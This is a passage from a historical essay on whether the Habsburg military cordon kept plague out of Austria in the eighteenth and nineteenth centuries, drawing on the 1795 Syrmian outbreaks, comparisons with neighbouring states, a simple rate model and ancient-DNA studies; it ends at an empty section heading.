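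Anđelija Nedeljković caught plague while visiting infected relatives in Krnješevci and died on 22 July at home in Irig, a town in the civilian part of Syrmia, behind the Military Frontier. When several poor people in the same part of town died, the district surgeon diagnosed putrid fever, a common illness there. Another explanation was that the poor had been eating badly baked bread from the new harvest. The surgeon re-examined two of the bodies and did not change his mind. But some townspeople knew the symptoms of plague and began to leave.

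The county physician, Andrea Buday, arrived in early August, took several days to confirm that it was plague, and traced it to Nedeljković. According to the writer Sava Tekelija, the deputy head of the county then announced the plague before posting any guards, so many people fled and took the disease with them. By the end of August more than 400 people in Irig were dead.

In Krnješevci, Aksentije Milutinović had acted much faster. As soon as he heard of plague, he surrounded the village with guards and used ditches and thorn barriers to separate the Frontier from the civilian county. Maksić writes that plague did not spread from Krnješevci to any other place in the Frontier. Petar Runjanin complained in his autobiography that the civilian officials and their doctors were meanwhile still arguing about whether it was plague.

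Franz von Schraud, the physician who directed the fight against the epidemic, counted 4,559 cases and 3,435 deaths among the 19,610 people of thirteen infected places. Irig had 4,813 inhabitants, of whom 3,389 fell ill and 2,548 died, about three-quarters of all the deaths Schraud recorded.

Franciscan friars in the region reported 4,705 deaths in total. Schraud's team was closer to the events, but it must have missed some deaths because families hid their sick and buried their dead in secret. His count covers thirteen places, which do not include Krnješevci itself or Karlovci, where the Orthodox metropolitan, Stefan Stratimirović, said there was also plague. The Franciscan figure may therefore be closer to the true total for Syrmia as a whole.

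### How inner cordons confined it at Vukovar

Vukovar, on the Danube, had 5,615 inhabitants and was built much like Irig, with houses packed together along narrow streets. Maksić compared Schraud's figures with the parish registers and an old list of the dead, and raised the count of plague deaths from 58 to 86. Even so, plague killed only 1.5 percent of the town, compared with 53 percent in Irig.

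Julijana Borovac brought plague to Vukovar on 12 August, after meeting a refugee from Krnješevci in Mirkovci, another Frontier village. The refugee had evidently left before Milutinović's guards arrived, or they had missed him. Borovac died about nine days later. In early September the physician Michael Gellei came from Novi Sad, and on his first day he found signs of plague on the old woman who had washed Borovac's body.

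Many people in Vukovar did not believe him. They blamed Borovac's death on a snakebite, though Schraud pointed out that the area had no poisonous snakes. They blamed another death on swollen neck glands and a third on a violent husband. The town lived on trade and crafts, and a quarantine would ruin business. The authorities also did not want to admit that plague had come through Mirkovci, because the Frontier was supposed to be safe and Mirkovci was officially free of infection.

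Gellei nevertheless closed off the whole quarter of Brdo, with 48 families and 226 people inside, and put a guard in front of every house. He had water brought in for the residents and food for the poorest. Towards the end of September the people of Brdo rebelled and about thirty escaped, but the local headman, Jovan Bakalović, searched the farms, huts and vineyards and brought them all back. His wife later died of plague.

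On 1 and 2 October officials moved the people of Brdo out of town. Families with cases went to a hospital of 56 separate huts, mostly dug into the ground, while those under suspicion went to a long building with 140 rooms. A cordon with a ditch and a high thorn barrier also surrounded the town. Officials set up a supervised market, like those on the Ottoman border, on the bridge between the old and new towns so that food could come in without contact. The last recorded plague death in Vukovar was on 25 December.

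Maksić concludes that Vukovar did so much better than Irig because Gellei isolated the infected houses and the quarter around them, while in Irig the disease could spread through the whole town. Faster diagnosis does not explain the difference, as Maksić points out. Gellei found plague about twenty days after it arrived in Vukovar, and diagnosis in Irig took roughly two weeks from the first death, or about three from the likely date of infection.

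This is convincing for contact between people, but guards at a door do not stop rats. Moving the families out of their houses may have helped more than locking them in, since it took them away from infected rats and fleas. Locking people in could even have made things worse, as it may have done in Požega. The season probably also helped Vukovar, because its outbreak lasted through a cold autumn, when fleas are usually less active, while Irig's came in high summer.

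### Why 1738 was so much worse than 1795

War evidently made it much more likely that plague would get past the cordon and spread widely, but not certain. In 1738 the border was moving, the army carried plague inland, and many of the men who normally guarded the cordon were needed for the fighting. The Habsburgs fought the Ottomans again from 1788 to 1791, and Serbia had epidemics throughout those years, according to *Suzbijanje epidemija u novovekovnoj Srbiji*. The Ottomans overran part of the Banat in 1788, yet Schultheisz lists no plague in Hungary during that war. His list has gaps, but he would hardly have missed another country-wide epidemic. Perhaps no infected battalion happened to march inland in 1788.

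The inner cordons also served very different purposes. In 1738 they had to guard hundreds of kilometres of river bank against an epidemic that had already spread across whole provinces. In 1795 plague was in about fifteen towns and villages, so officials could surround each one, and in Vukovar each house. The region was also at peace, and officials had doctors and troops to spare.

An inner cordon was useful only if somebody recognised plague in time to set it up. The border stations did not need a diagnosis, because until 1785 they detained everyone. Inner cordons depended on a district surgeon who might never have seen plague, in a town whose people had strong reasons to want another explanation. The longer the border kept plague out, the fewer surgeons would have seen a case. Vukovar had been free of plague for about fifty years when Borovac came home.

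### Did plague really never return after 1763?

Transylvania had a plague epidemic in 1770 and 1771, and Syrmia had one in 1795 and 1796 that killed well over three thousand people. Bronza is therefore wrong to write that plague never again appeared on Habsburg territory once the system was fully built, after 1763. He also writes that in the earlier period plague appeared only in Hungary and Croatia, in 1739 to 1742, which leaves out the tens of thousands who died in Transylvania.

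There were further outbreaks in the nineteenth century. Brașov had a recorded plague epidemic in 1813, when a severe epidemic was raging just across the mountains in Wallachia. A study by Skenderović, cited by Maksić, covers plague in 1815 and 1816 at Jasenovac and Hrvatska Dubica, on the Sava and the Una, directly opposite Bosnia. These outbreaks may help explain why the nearby Gradiška regiment spent so many days on the cordon in 1817, though Serbia had an epidemic that year too. Makarska, on the Dalmatian coast, also had plague in 1815. Austria had just taken Dalmatia back from the French, so Makarska was Habsburg territory, but it was beyond the western end of the cordon.

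The next obvious danger was the Russo-Turkish war of 1828 and 1829, when plague spread among the armies on the lower Danube. There is no clear record of it crossing into Habsburg territory, but Schultheisz's list of plague epidemics ends in 1795, so it can't be used to confirm this.

Bronza's claim would be roughly right if it were about epidemics spreading through the Monarchy, because each known outbreak after 1763 stayed within a single border province.

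### Which standard did the cordon meet?

The cordon never kept out every case of plague for more than a few decades at a time. The longest gap between known outbreaks behind the line in the eighteenth century was twenty-four years, from 1771 to 1795, and minor outbreaks may be missing from the record. That is still a long time, given that there was plague on the Ottoman side about every second year.

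By the second standard, that plague should not spread beyond the frontier provinces, the cordon failed disastrously between 1738 and 1744. It failed again on a much smaller scale in 1755 and 1756, when plague reached Bereg, but seems to have met the standard from then on. This depends on counting all of Syrmia as frontier, since Irig and Vukovar were both in the civilian county behind the soldiers' villages. If plague had to stay within the Military Frontier itself, the cordon failed again in 1795.

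Vienna, Bohemia and the Austrian provinces had no epidemic after the cordon became permanent, so it always met the third standard. In 1739, however, the border stations were not what protected them, because plague was already hundreds of kilometres past the stations. Whatever stopped it at the edge of Lower Austria was inside the Monarchy. Plague may have reached that inner defence again in 1742 and 1744, since Schultheisz calls those epidemics country-wide and western Hungary borders Lower Austria. No known outbreak after 1744 reached it, because none came within 300 kilometres of Vienna.

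## Did the cordon keep plague out, or was plague retreating anyway?

Vienna had its last plague epidemic in 1712 or 1713, about fifteen years before quarantine on the Ottoman border became permanent, so the cordon can't explain why plague left the city. At most it explains why plague never came back, and even that is open to doubt, because plague was disappearing from much of Europe. Pešalj dates its disappearance from western Europe, Spain, Portugal and Italy to the 1670s onwards, from Scandinavia and the Baltic to after 1715, and from Moscow and central Russia to after 1772. The date of Vienna's last epidemic fits this pattern even without the cordon.

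### The case for the cordon

Most historians who have studied the cordon closely think it worked. Erna Lesky titled her 1957 article "The Austrian plague front", and Gunther Rothenberg's 1973 title refers to "the control of the bubonic plague". Ingrao and Pešalj call the cordon an "unparalleled public health institution" that effectively blocked plague from the Ottoman Balkans. Balázs and Foley also consider it a success and give much of the credit to the legislation of 1770. Daniel Panzac, the historian of Ottoman plague, identified permanence as the specifically Habsburg innovation.

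The best evidence that the cordon kept plague out is that, from the mid-1740s until about 1840, plague was common on the Ottoman bank of the Sava but rare on the Habsburg bank. The weather, houses and rats were presumably much the same on both banks. The people were also similar to some extent, since many Habsburg border soldiers came from families that had left Ottoman territory. The most obvious difference that could affect plague was the quarantine.

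The rivers and mountains along most of the border probably could not have kept plague out alone. Plague had crossed into Croatia and Slavonia repeatedly between 1677 and 1716, despite the same natural barriers.

Northern Serbia is a better test because the border moved across it. The Habsburgs held the province from 1718 to 1739, and the first cordon ran to the south of it. *Venetian Rule and Control of Plague Epidemics on the Ionian Islands* (Konstantinidou, Mantadakis and colleagues, 2009) lists waves of plague in the southern Balkans in 1728–31 and 1733–40. Yet the Habsburg lands had no major outbreak until the war of 1737. After the province went back to the Ottomans, Serbia had plague in 1742, 1762, 1792 and 1795, among other years.

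This is fairly good evidence, though it covers only about ten years, and some of the epidemics Bronza lists for 1729 to 1732 may have been in Habsburg Serbia.

The war broke up the first cordon, and plague reached Buda less than two years after the war began. This doesn't by itself show that the cordon had been keeping plague out, because the war also sent infected soldiers marching inland.

Panzac also noted that plague ended in the Balkans in the early 1840s, just as the Ottomans were setting up a network of quarantine stations there, according to *The End of Plague in Europe* (Stenseth, Dean and Bramanti, 2022). If so, plague stopped on each side of the border after quarantine began on that side, about a century apart. Anyone who argues that plague was retreating anyway would have to explain that gap.

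### Slack and Appleby

The wider dispute began with Britain and western Europe, where plague disappeared in the later seventeenth century. In 1980 Andrew Appleby reviewed the usual explanations, including quarantine, in *The Disappearance of Plague: A Continuing Puzzle* and found none of them adequate. He suggested that rats might gradually have become resistant to the infection. Fleas stay on a rat that survives plague, so fewer of them would have moved to people.

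Paul Slack, a historian at Oxford, replied a year later, defending quarantine. Population historians at Cambridge summarise his argument on their website and find it convincing (Campop 2025). Slack held that plague always came to Britain from abroad. He thought it stopped coming after the 1660s partly because Britain quarantined ships more strictly, and partly because continental governments controlled plague better, so fewer infected ships set out. On this view, every country that kept plague out also protected its neighbours, and the Habsburg cordon would have been useful well beyond the Habsburg lands.

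The cities of northern Italy had fought plague with isolation since the Black Death, mostly in vain, so anyone who credits quarantine with plague's retreat must explain why it suddenly succeeded everywhere. Macfarlane (2002) raises this objection in *Theories to explain the decline of plague*. He accepts that quarantine helped in the eighteenth century but can't see how it explains the decline of plague in the 1660s, and he quotes a claim that quarantine did not noticeably improve between 1660 and the end of the eighteenth century.

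That claim is hard to reconcile with the Habsburg border, where a permanent line replaced temporary ones in the 1720s. Temporary cordons also had some success in the 1660s, keeping plague away from Paris in 1667 and 1668.

A gradual improvement in quarantine can also have a sudden effect. If each infected town passed plague on to 1.1 other towns on average, an epidemic would grow as it crossed the continent. If slightly better controls cut the average to 0.9, every epidemic would eventually die out, even though nine of every eleven transmissions still took place. Quarantine in the 1660s therefore only had to improve enough to bring the average below one.

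Slack has since become more cautious. In *The last great plagues in Europe* (2021), he cites early genetic results suggesting that some strains had been in the West for over a century while others were arriving from the East. He concludes that nobody can now confidently argue that quarantine banished plague from Europe altogether. He still thinks it protected particular regions, such as most of France in 1720, and that over time it made epidemics much less likely to return.

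His change of mind matters more for Britain than for the cordon. If plague was living in western cities, stopping ships could not have ended it alone. On the Habsburg border, nobody doubts that plague was present on the Ottoman side and could be carried across. Medieval.eu, reporting on another genetic study, describes a lineage that spread into Europe from the Ottoman Empire in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

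People at the time had a similar disagreement. *Perceptions of plague in eighteenth‐century Europe* (Slack, 2022) finds that governments all insisted on strict quarantine, while physicians were more divided than ever. Some critics thought it might be better to let an epidemic run its course.

### Would anything else have stopped at the Sava?

Most of the rival explanations were meant to account for plague's disappearance from London or Amsterdam. To apply to the Habsburg border, they have to explain why plague became rare in Slavonia while it stayed common in Serbia. Many also do not easily account for the 1795 epidemic in Irig.

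The outbreak at Irig is hard to reconcile with the idea that people had become immune. The town had probably been free of plague for about fifty years, and its people showed no sign of protection when the disease returned. Macfarlane found it implausible that all Europeans became immune almost overnight after three centuries of dying from plague. Stenseth and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether people developed any protection. Even if western Europeans did, people on the two banks of the Sava were too closely related for inherited resistance to explain the difference in plague between them.

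The idea that the plague bacterium became milder deserves more weight, because there is some physical evidence for it. Stenseth and colleagues describe genetic changes that appeared in the bacterium towards the end of both the ancient pandemic and the one that began with the Black Death. The changes affect important genes and may have made the disease less severe. Some researchers think these changes ended the pandemics. Stenseth and colleagues think it more likely that the bacterium was adapting to a new host, but they call the question open.

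Whatever those changes did, the strain that reached Irig killed more than half the town, so it was not mild. Plague also killed about 30 percent or more of the people in Marseille in 1720 and in Moscow in 1770–71. Infection in Slavonia usually came from across the river, so a milder strain would have been milder in Serbia too.

The usual theory about rats is that plague retreated because the brown rat replaced the black rat, which lived closer to people. Macfarlane rejects this for western Europe because the brown rat reached England only in about 1728 and most of the continent in the 1750s, long after plague had gone. The dates fit the Habsburg lands much better, since the last epidemic to spread right across Hungary was in 1744, just before the brown rat would have arrived. But the brown rat can also carry plague, and it swims well, so there is no good reason why it would have settled in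 Slavonia but not in Serbia.

Appleby's theory that plague retreated because rats became resistant to it has the same problem. Slack pointed out that in Turkey, where plague continued, the disease showed no sign of becoming less infectious or less deadly. Rats on the Ottoman side had been exposed to plague at least as often as rats on the Habsburg side, so they should have become resistant first.

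Some researchers also doubt that rats were so important in European epidemics. Stenseth and colleagues note that eyewitnesses in Asia described rats dying in large numbers before or during outbreaks, but none in Europe did. They find growing support for the idea that parasites living on people and in their homes spread the disease. If so, the cordon was better designed than its founders could have known, because it controlled people and their clothes much more tightly than it controlled rats.

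The speed at which plague spread also suggests that the cordon could keep it out. According to *Epidemiology of the Black Death and successive waves of plague*, rat-borne plague moved overland at only 12 to 15 kilometres a year in places such as South Africa in the early twentieth century. At that pace, plague would have needed at least twenty years to cover the 300 kilometres from the border to Buda, but in 1737–39 it took about sixteen months. People or their goods must have carried it, and those were what the stations stopped.

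Rats could still have brought plague over the border slowly. The Military Frontier was 15 to 50 kilometres deep, so an infection passing from rat to rat would have crossed it in one to four years without the sentries noticing. Plague was often present on the Ottoman side but rarely turned up behind the Frontier, so this kind of spread must have been rare there, perhaps because the rivers prevented it.

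In a computer model described in Travis's *Model explains bubonic plague's persistence*, Matthew Keeling and Chris Gilligan of Cambridge found that plague could survive for years among a city's rats without causing a human epidemic. Venice and other cities may therefore already have had plague when people thought it had slipped past the quarantine. If this had been common in Hungary after 1744, towns far from the border that had suffered earlier epidemics, such as Buda and Debrecen, should have had new outbreaks of their own. But the known outbreaks were in the border provinces, except for one that reached Bereg in 1755–56.

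Better housing and hygiene were a popular explanation in Britain for plague's retreat. Thomas Malthus credited drains, wider streets and airier houses in London, while others credited the Great Fire of 1666. But the fire did not burn the districts where most people had died of plague, and Macfarlane objects that many of the improvements came after plague had gone. Along the Sava, houses on the Habsburg side were not obviously better than those on the Ottoman side. Irig and much of Vukovar were crowded and poor.

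Housing could still have mattered farther inland. An infected traveller who reached Vienna in 1795 might have started a smaller epidemic than in 1679, because more people lived in brick houses and changed their linen often. Nobody can test this, because no epidemic began there. Housing may therefore help explain why the core of the Monarchy stayed free of plague, but not why the border provinces had so little of it.

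Climate is an even weaker explanation. Weather affects wild rodents and fleas and could change how often plague spreads from its natural reservoirs, but a warmer or drier century would have affected Belgrade as much as Zemun. It would also have reduced plague in the Ottoman Balkans, where there is little sign of a decline before the nineteenth century.

Another theory is that trade moved away from the infected routes. Northern Europeans turned to the Atlantic, and goods from India came by sea instead of by caravan through Asia Minor. Macfarlane thinks this change was too gradual to explain plague's retreat in the 1660s. The theory clearly doesn't fit the Habsburg case, since trade with the Ottomans grew throughout the eighteenth century while epidemics became rarer.

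The best alternative explanation is the decline in border wars. The Habsburgs fought the Ottomans in 1683–99, 1716–18 and 1737–39, and then not again until 1788. The second cordon built its reputation mostly during those years of peace. Ingrao and Pešalj note that the sultans stayed neutral during the European wars of succession, when an attack would have been most dangerous.

Peace explains why plague could stop at a political border, because armies were the most dangerous traffic across it. But merchants, migrants and smugglers kept crossing in peacetime, and peace did not prevent epidemics in Dalmatia and the Ottoman provinces. Border soldiers also marched west to fight Prussia and France, sometimes while there was plague across the river from their home villages, and are not known to have carried it with them. Nor did the war of 1788–91 bring any known epidemic to Hungary. The effects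 of peace and quarantine are hard to separate, though, because the quarantine stations could only work properly behind a stable border.

### How the neighbours fared

The closest comparison is Venetian Dalmatia, which also bordered Bosnia but used temporary cordons. The neighbouring Karlovac district, on the Habsburg side, got its permanent stations in 1753. Dalmatia had four epidemics after that, but none are recorded in the Karlovac district.

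Dalmatia and the Karlovac district both faced the 1763 epidemic in Bosnia. Plague had reached Dalmatia by December, but the Karlovac district escaped it. This is about the closest the record comes to a fair test, but the provinces differed. Dalmatia was a narrow strip of coast where most people lived close to the border, and plague could also arrive there by ship. The Habsburg authorities closed the border completely, which caused hunger in Lika. The comparison is therefore partly between a temporary cordon in Dalmatia and a total Habsburg blockade, and it doesn't show how well the ordinary quarantine worked.

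Venice had a stricter system against plague in the Ionian Islands, off the western coast of Greece, than in Dalmatia. It included quarantine stations, coastal guards and daily health reports. Konstantinidou and colleagues count eight epidemics in the islands in the seventeenth century and three in the eighteenth. On the Greek mainland opposite, under Ottoman rule, only fourteen years of the eighteenth century were free of plague. Corfu, the island most important to Venice, had no plague between 1673 and the end of Venetian rule in 1797, although its people traded constantly with the mainland.

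The drop from eight to three could partly be luck. One of the four islands, Leukada, became Venetian only in 1684, and the other three had eight epidemics in the seventeenth century and two in the eighteenth. If the risk had stayed the same, two or fewer of those ten epidemics would still fall in the eighteenth century about one time in eighteen. The mainland figure counts every year with plague anywhere in the peninsula, so a single Greek town would have had many more healthy years than the figure suggests.

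The way plague entered the Ionian Islands makes their case more convincing. In the seventeenth century, it escaped from the quarantine stations, mainly through negligence. Venice then extended the stations and tightened their rules, and two of the three later epidemics began instead with a wrong diagnosis or a late report. This suggests that the stations had become better at holding infected people. However, the islands were surrounded by sea, unlike the Habsburg border.

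Poland and Russia had no permanent cordon. Pešalj thinks they could manage without one because the steppe, a sparsely populated grassland, lay between them and the Ottomans. This buffer failed during the Russo-Turkish war that began in 1768, and plague reached Moscow, while the Habsburg lands had an epidemic only in Transylvania.

The cordon may not explain the difference, because Russia was fighting in the war while the Habsburgs were neutral. Russian soldiers and supplies moved back and forth between the infected provinces and the interior. In that respect, Moscow in 1771 looks more like Buda in 1739 than like a Habsburg city without a cordon.

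Russia also provides some evidence that a permanent cordon was unnecessary. Plague disappeared from Moscow and central Russia after 1772 without one, so a large state next to the Ottomans could apparently keep its heartland free of plague with distance and temporary measures. But Vienna was only about 350 kilometres from the border, with no steppe in between, so temporary measures might not have been enough there.

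Marseille shows how a permanent quarantine could fail. In May 1720 a ship arrived from the eastern Mediterranean with a cargo that included cotton and silk. Several people had died on the voyage, and Livorno had already refused it entry. Marseille quarantined it, but powerful merchants wanted the cargo for a trade fair and pressed the authorities to release it. The epidemic that followed killed between a third and a half of the city's 90,000 people. Messina, in Sicily, had a plague epidemic in 1743. Pešalj nevertheless counts both among the outbreaks that the authorities successfully contained.

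These failures are evidence against the view that plague was fading away on its own. Western Europe had been almost free of it for decades when infected goods reached Marseille, a rich French port, in 1720, yet the disease was as deadly as ever. The city could still have an epidemic, so its freedom from plague since the previous century must have had another cause.

### What a hundred years without an epidemic can prove

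Between 1740 and 1840 no plague epidemic reached Vienna, Bohemia or the Austrian provinces. Suppose that epidemics arrived there at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in a hundred years is then e^(−100*r*), which is 5 percent when *r* is 0.03 and smaller at higher rates. The true rate was therefore probably below about three epidemics per century.

This result is surprisingly weak, because 3 in 100 is roughly the rate from before the cordon, when Vienna had major epidemics a little over thirty years apart, in 1679 and 1712–13. That earlier rate is very uncertain, since it rests on only two epidemics. Both fell in the fifty years or so before the cordon became permanent, and none came in the hundred years or so after. If the risk had never changed, the chance of both falling in the first third of the whole period would be one in nine.

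Plague clearly declined, but much of the decline happened before the 1720s, so that part can't count in the cordon's favour. The calculation treats every year as a separate trial, even though the danger came in clusters, especially in wartime. A century with only a few really dangerous periods is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Even a firm figure for the rate would not tell us why it was low. The yearly rate of epidemics in the core is the product of three numbers:

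*r* = *N* × *q* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of infected people, animals or goods that arrive at the border in a year, *q* is the share of them that get through, and *p* is the chance that each one that gets through starts an epidemic in the core. A good cordon makes *q* small. If plague retreats on the other side, *N* falls. Better housing, a milder bacterium or quick action by doctors inland would reduce *p*. The table shows three made-up cases that all produce one epidemic per century.

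| | Infected arrivals per year (*N*) | Share that leak through (*q*) | Chance that a leak starts an epidemic in the core (*p*) | Epidemics per year (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tight cordon | 20 | 1% | 5% | 0.01 |
| Few infected arrivals | 0.5 | 40% | 5% | 0.01 |
| Leaks that rarely spread | 20 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.01 |

The absence of epidemics in Vienna is not enough to tell these cases apart, even though the cordon stops ninety-nine out of a hundred arrivals in the first and misses half of them in the third.

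Infected arrivals can't have been very rare, because plague was present across the border about every second year and trade was growing. Some cases turned up inside the stations, such as the three servants at Zemun in 1768, and Adam Chenot saw enough of them to base a theory of plague on them. This evidence counts against the second row of the table, although half an infected arrival a year would still add up to fifty in a century.

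The cordon certainly leaked. The border lands had at least five outbreaks between 1744 and 1840, most of which probably began with something that got past the line. Pešalj writes in *Administrative Capacity*, a chapter of the same study, that one infected traveller slipping between the official crossings could have caused a major epidemic. That was possible, but it can't have been the usual result, or the people who crossed secretly near Zemun would have caused more trouble than they did.

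None of the five outbreaks reached the core, but five is too few to be confident that the inner cordons and the doctors were the reason. Even if each outbreak had a 45 percent chance of reaching the core, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none did.

Later outbreaks show that *p*, the chance that a leak would spread, can become very small. Stenseth and colleagues report 1,692 recorded cases of plague in Europe between 1899 and 1950, nearly all in ports and on islands. Ships brought the infection in repeatedly, yet most outbreaks stayed small. Glasgow had only 35 cases in 1900, after officials traced contacts, isolated the sick and disinfected homes and clothing. But Glasgow had telegraphs and hospitals, and its doctors knew about the bacterium. The surgeon in Irig had mistaken plague for another fever, so *p* was surely much higher there.

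A full count of plague cases inside the border stations would help a good deal. A hundred cases over the century would mean the stations were intercepting real danger, while two or three would suggest that few infected travellers and goods ever reached the border. The count would still miss infections that got past the stations and died out unnoticed, so *q* would remain partly a guess.

### What the shorter quarantines after 1785 add

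The reform of 1785 deliberately changed *q*, so it should be a test. If the long quarantine of travellers had been keeping plague out, shortening it should have let more in. Between 1744 and 1785 there were two known outbreaks in the border lands and Bereg, about one every twenty years. Between 1785 and 1840 there were three, about one every eighteen years. The core had none in either period.

When officials cut a traveller's wait from forty-two days to twenty, almost nothing happened. That result would be expected whether plague was retreating anyway or the cordon was keeping it out. Plague normally shows itself within a week, so the shorter wait caught nearly as many infected people as the longer one. Goods also still had to wait, and the guards stayed on the line.

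Ending quarantine for most travellers in healthy times was riskier, and it may have let in the epidemic in Syrmia ten years later. But comparing three outbreaks with two is not enough to show whether the rate changed after 1785. Even if the true rate had doubled, we would have had little chance of detecting it.

The reform makes it harder to argue that the cordon's success depended on holding every traveller for three to six weeks, because the border provinces did about as well for half a century without that practice. Whatever protection the cordon gave must have come largely from treating goods, turning back the sick, watching the paths and adjusting the rules when news of plague arrived.

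### How confident can each side be?

Supporters of the cordon can be quite confident, perhaps 90 percent, that it reduced the number of epidemics in the border provinces. The difference in plague between the two banks of the Sava lasted for about a century, and no other explanation accounts for it nearly as well. The cases of Habsburg Serbia, Dalmatia and Corfu are also consistent with this, although each has complications.

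It is much less certain that the permanent cordon saved Vienna. With no border controls at all, Slavonia and Transylvania would have had more outbreaks, and one of them would probably have reached the Habsburg core at some point in a hundred years. But without a permanent cordon, the government would have gone on using temporary ones, which kept plague out of Austria in 1719 but had failed to a few years earlier. Under that policy, there was perhaps a slightly better than even chance of at least one more epidemic in the core, though the record is too thin for a firmer estimate.

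The cordon can't explain why plague retreated before the 1720s or why it retreated from western Europe, and Vienna's century without plague may have been partly luck. But the case that plague was retreating anyway is much weaker at the Habsburg border itself, because the Ottoman provinces across the river were still having epidemics a century after Vienna's last one.

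## Where did the plague persist, and how did the cordon end?

In 1838 the Ottoman government introduced its own quarantine, and within six years plague had disappeared from most of the empire. Pešalj, citing Daniel Panzac, dates its disappearance to 1840 in the Balkans, 1842 in Syria, 1843 in Anatolia and 1844 in Egypt. The cordon then had almost no plague left to stop, and the Habsburg government gave up most of it in the 1850s.

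Whether the Ottoman quarantines ended the plague depends partly on where it persisted between epidemics. Quarantine can stop travellers from carrying an infection between cities, but it can't eliminate it from wild rodents.

### Istanbul and the trade routes

Before 1517, plague reached the Ottomans about once every ten years, usually from the Christian states of the Mediterranean to the west. The Ottomans conquered Syria and Egypt in 1517, Rhodes in 1522 and Cyprus in 1571. These conquests put the main pilgrimage sites, caravan routes and sea lanes of the eastern Mediterranean under one government, with free travel between them. Between 1517 and 1570, epidemics came about every three years. After 1570, plague was almost always present somewhere in the empire.

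Pešalj takes this history from Nükhet Varlık, a historian of Ottoman plague, who argues that Istanbul became a "self-sustaining plague-producing engine". An epidemic in a single town normally ends when it runs out of people or rats to infect. In a network of towns, it can spread to another town before that happens and return years later, when births and migration have added new people to infect. Istanbul was at the centre of the network, and newcomers arrived constantly.

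The rising frequency fits this explanation well, but some of the rise may come from how historians count. An empire on three continents has many more places where plague could occur, so saying that plague was "always present" after 1570 means less than it would for a single province. A larger state also leaves more records.

Habsburg officials usually wrote as if plague were native to Turkey, although Christian Europe had once suffered from it about as often. Ottoman subjects also took steps to avoid it. The sixteenth-century law code of Süleyman the Magnificent approved of leaving an infected place, and wealthy families went to the countryside during epidemics. In 1792 villagers in northern Serbia took their cattle and provisions deep into the forest and lived in straw huts until the plague had passed, while the Ottoman garrison of Smederevo shut itself in the fortress.

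This history doesn't make the cordon unreasonable, because an official at Zemun needed to know whether there was plague in Belgrade, not who had infected whom three centuries earlier. But it is evidence against the idea that something permanent about Ottoman land or people produced the disease.

### Wild rodents

Burrowing rodents could have sustained plague without trade. *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* (2020) mentions speculation that jerboas, small hopping rodents, were hosts in Anatolia. It cites Varlık for this, so she evidently doesn't treat the city and the countryside as rival explanations.

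Plague certainly has a wild reservoir just east of the old Ottoman border with Persia. *The surveillance of plague among rodents and dogs in Western Iran* (2023) reports blood tests on rodents that indicate the bacterium still circulates there. Plague can go undetected in such places for ten years or more, so a long gap between epidemics doesn't show that an Ottoman province was free of it.

The evidence for the Balkans is much thinner. Stenseth, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for persistent natural plague reservoirs in historical and modern Europe*, asked whether the European environment could support a lasting reservoir. They began with the Chinese counties where plague lives in wild rodents today. They divided the map into squares of about ten kilometres and fitted a statistical model to the soil chemistry, climate, altitude and number of host species in each square. They tested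 the model on the United States before applying it to Europe.

Only 0.6 percent of Europe was rated suitable, in parts of Spain, Portugal, southern France, Italy and eastern Greece. Climate reconstructions for the past two thousand years gave even lower figures. Europe also has fewer host species, averaging 12 in a given area compared with 15 in China and 20 in the United States.

In the American test, the model was only slightly more accurate than a map showing no reservoirs at all. It classified 77.5 percent of the area correctly, but real reservoirs cover only 24.1 percent, so the empty map would have been correct for about 75.9 percent. The model also missed nearly half of the real reservoir area. It still marked almost a quarter of the United States as suitable, compared with less than one percent of Europe. That contrast is probably real, even if the European figure is too low.

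The study had no data for most of the Balkans, including Serbia and Bosnia, which is a bigger problem for the history of the cordon. Stenseth and colleagues also leave open whether a Balkan reservoir lasted from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth and then died out. In a reply to the study, *A step forward toward solving the main mysteries*, Alfani (2023) finds its conclusion reasonable for western and central Europe. He thinks the lack of suitable conditions may have made it fairly easy for that region to get rid of plague, but nobody has shown the same for the land between Belgrade and Istanbul.

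Plague could also have lived in town rats. *Molecular phylogenies of the plague microbe Yersinia pestis* (2023) argues that all the vanished European reservoirs were of this kind and that the bacterium had come from Asia. Because rats travel with grain, such a reservoir would have depended on trade nearly as much as Varlık's network did.

### What the ancient DNA adds

Teeth from plague graves can preserve the bacterium's DNA, and geneticists can use small mutations to work out how strains are related. European strains should form their own branch of the family tree if plague stayed in or near Europe after the Black Death, but should be scattered among Asian strains if every European epidemic was introduced separately from Asia's varied plague populations.

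Bos, Herbig and colleagues (2016), in *Eighteenth century Yersinia pestis genomes reveal the long-term persistence*, examined 20 teeth from a mass grave in Marseille, where the epidemic of 1720 had flared up again in 1722. Five yielded genomes. The strain descended from the one that caused the Black Death, and nobody has found it in any living plague population. Bos and colleagues conclude that it had survived for at least three centuries, most likely in animals in Europe or western Asia. They could not pinpoint where, because Marseille was a busy port that received ships from many places.

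Spyrou, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *Phylogeography of the second plague pandemic*, tested 206 teeth from ten sites in England, France, Germany, Switzerland and Russia, and reconstructed 34 genomes of the plague bacterium. After the Black Death, the bacterium split into at least two groups. One caused outbreaks in Germany and Switzerland between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. The other included strains from seventeenth-century London and from Marseille. Spyrou and colleagues suggest that plague may have had more than one reservoir in or close to Europe.

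More recent work supports both local survival and reintroduction, at different times. Parker, Hiss and colleagues conclude in *14th century Yersinia pestis genomes support emergence of pestis secunda within Europe* (2023) that the next great wave after the Black Death, in 1356–66, began inside Europe. Guellil and colleagues reported in 2020 that an eighteenth-century plague genome from Chechnya, in the northern Caucasus, belonged to the same lineage as the later European genomes. They argued that plague had spread west in several waves from a reservoir outside Europe.

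These results make it unlikely that each epidemic came separately from distant parts of Asia. They fit a closer reservoir, but can't show whether it was in Istanbul, Anatolia or the Caucasus, since any of these could have produced the same family tree. Neither Bos nor Spyrou sampled teeth from Ottoman territory. The Marseille genomes are probably the closest substitute, because the ship that started that epidemic came from the eastern Mediterranean and presumably carried a strain that had been circulating in Ottoman ports.

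The Ottoman Empire as a whole was therefore a reservoir of plague. It is much less likely that Serbia or Bosnia could have sustained plague without new arrivals from the rest of the empire. How plague disappeared from the Balkans is some of the best evidence on that point.

### New quarantines on the Ottoman side

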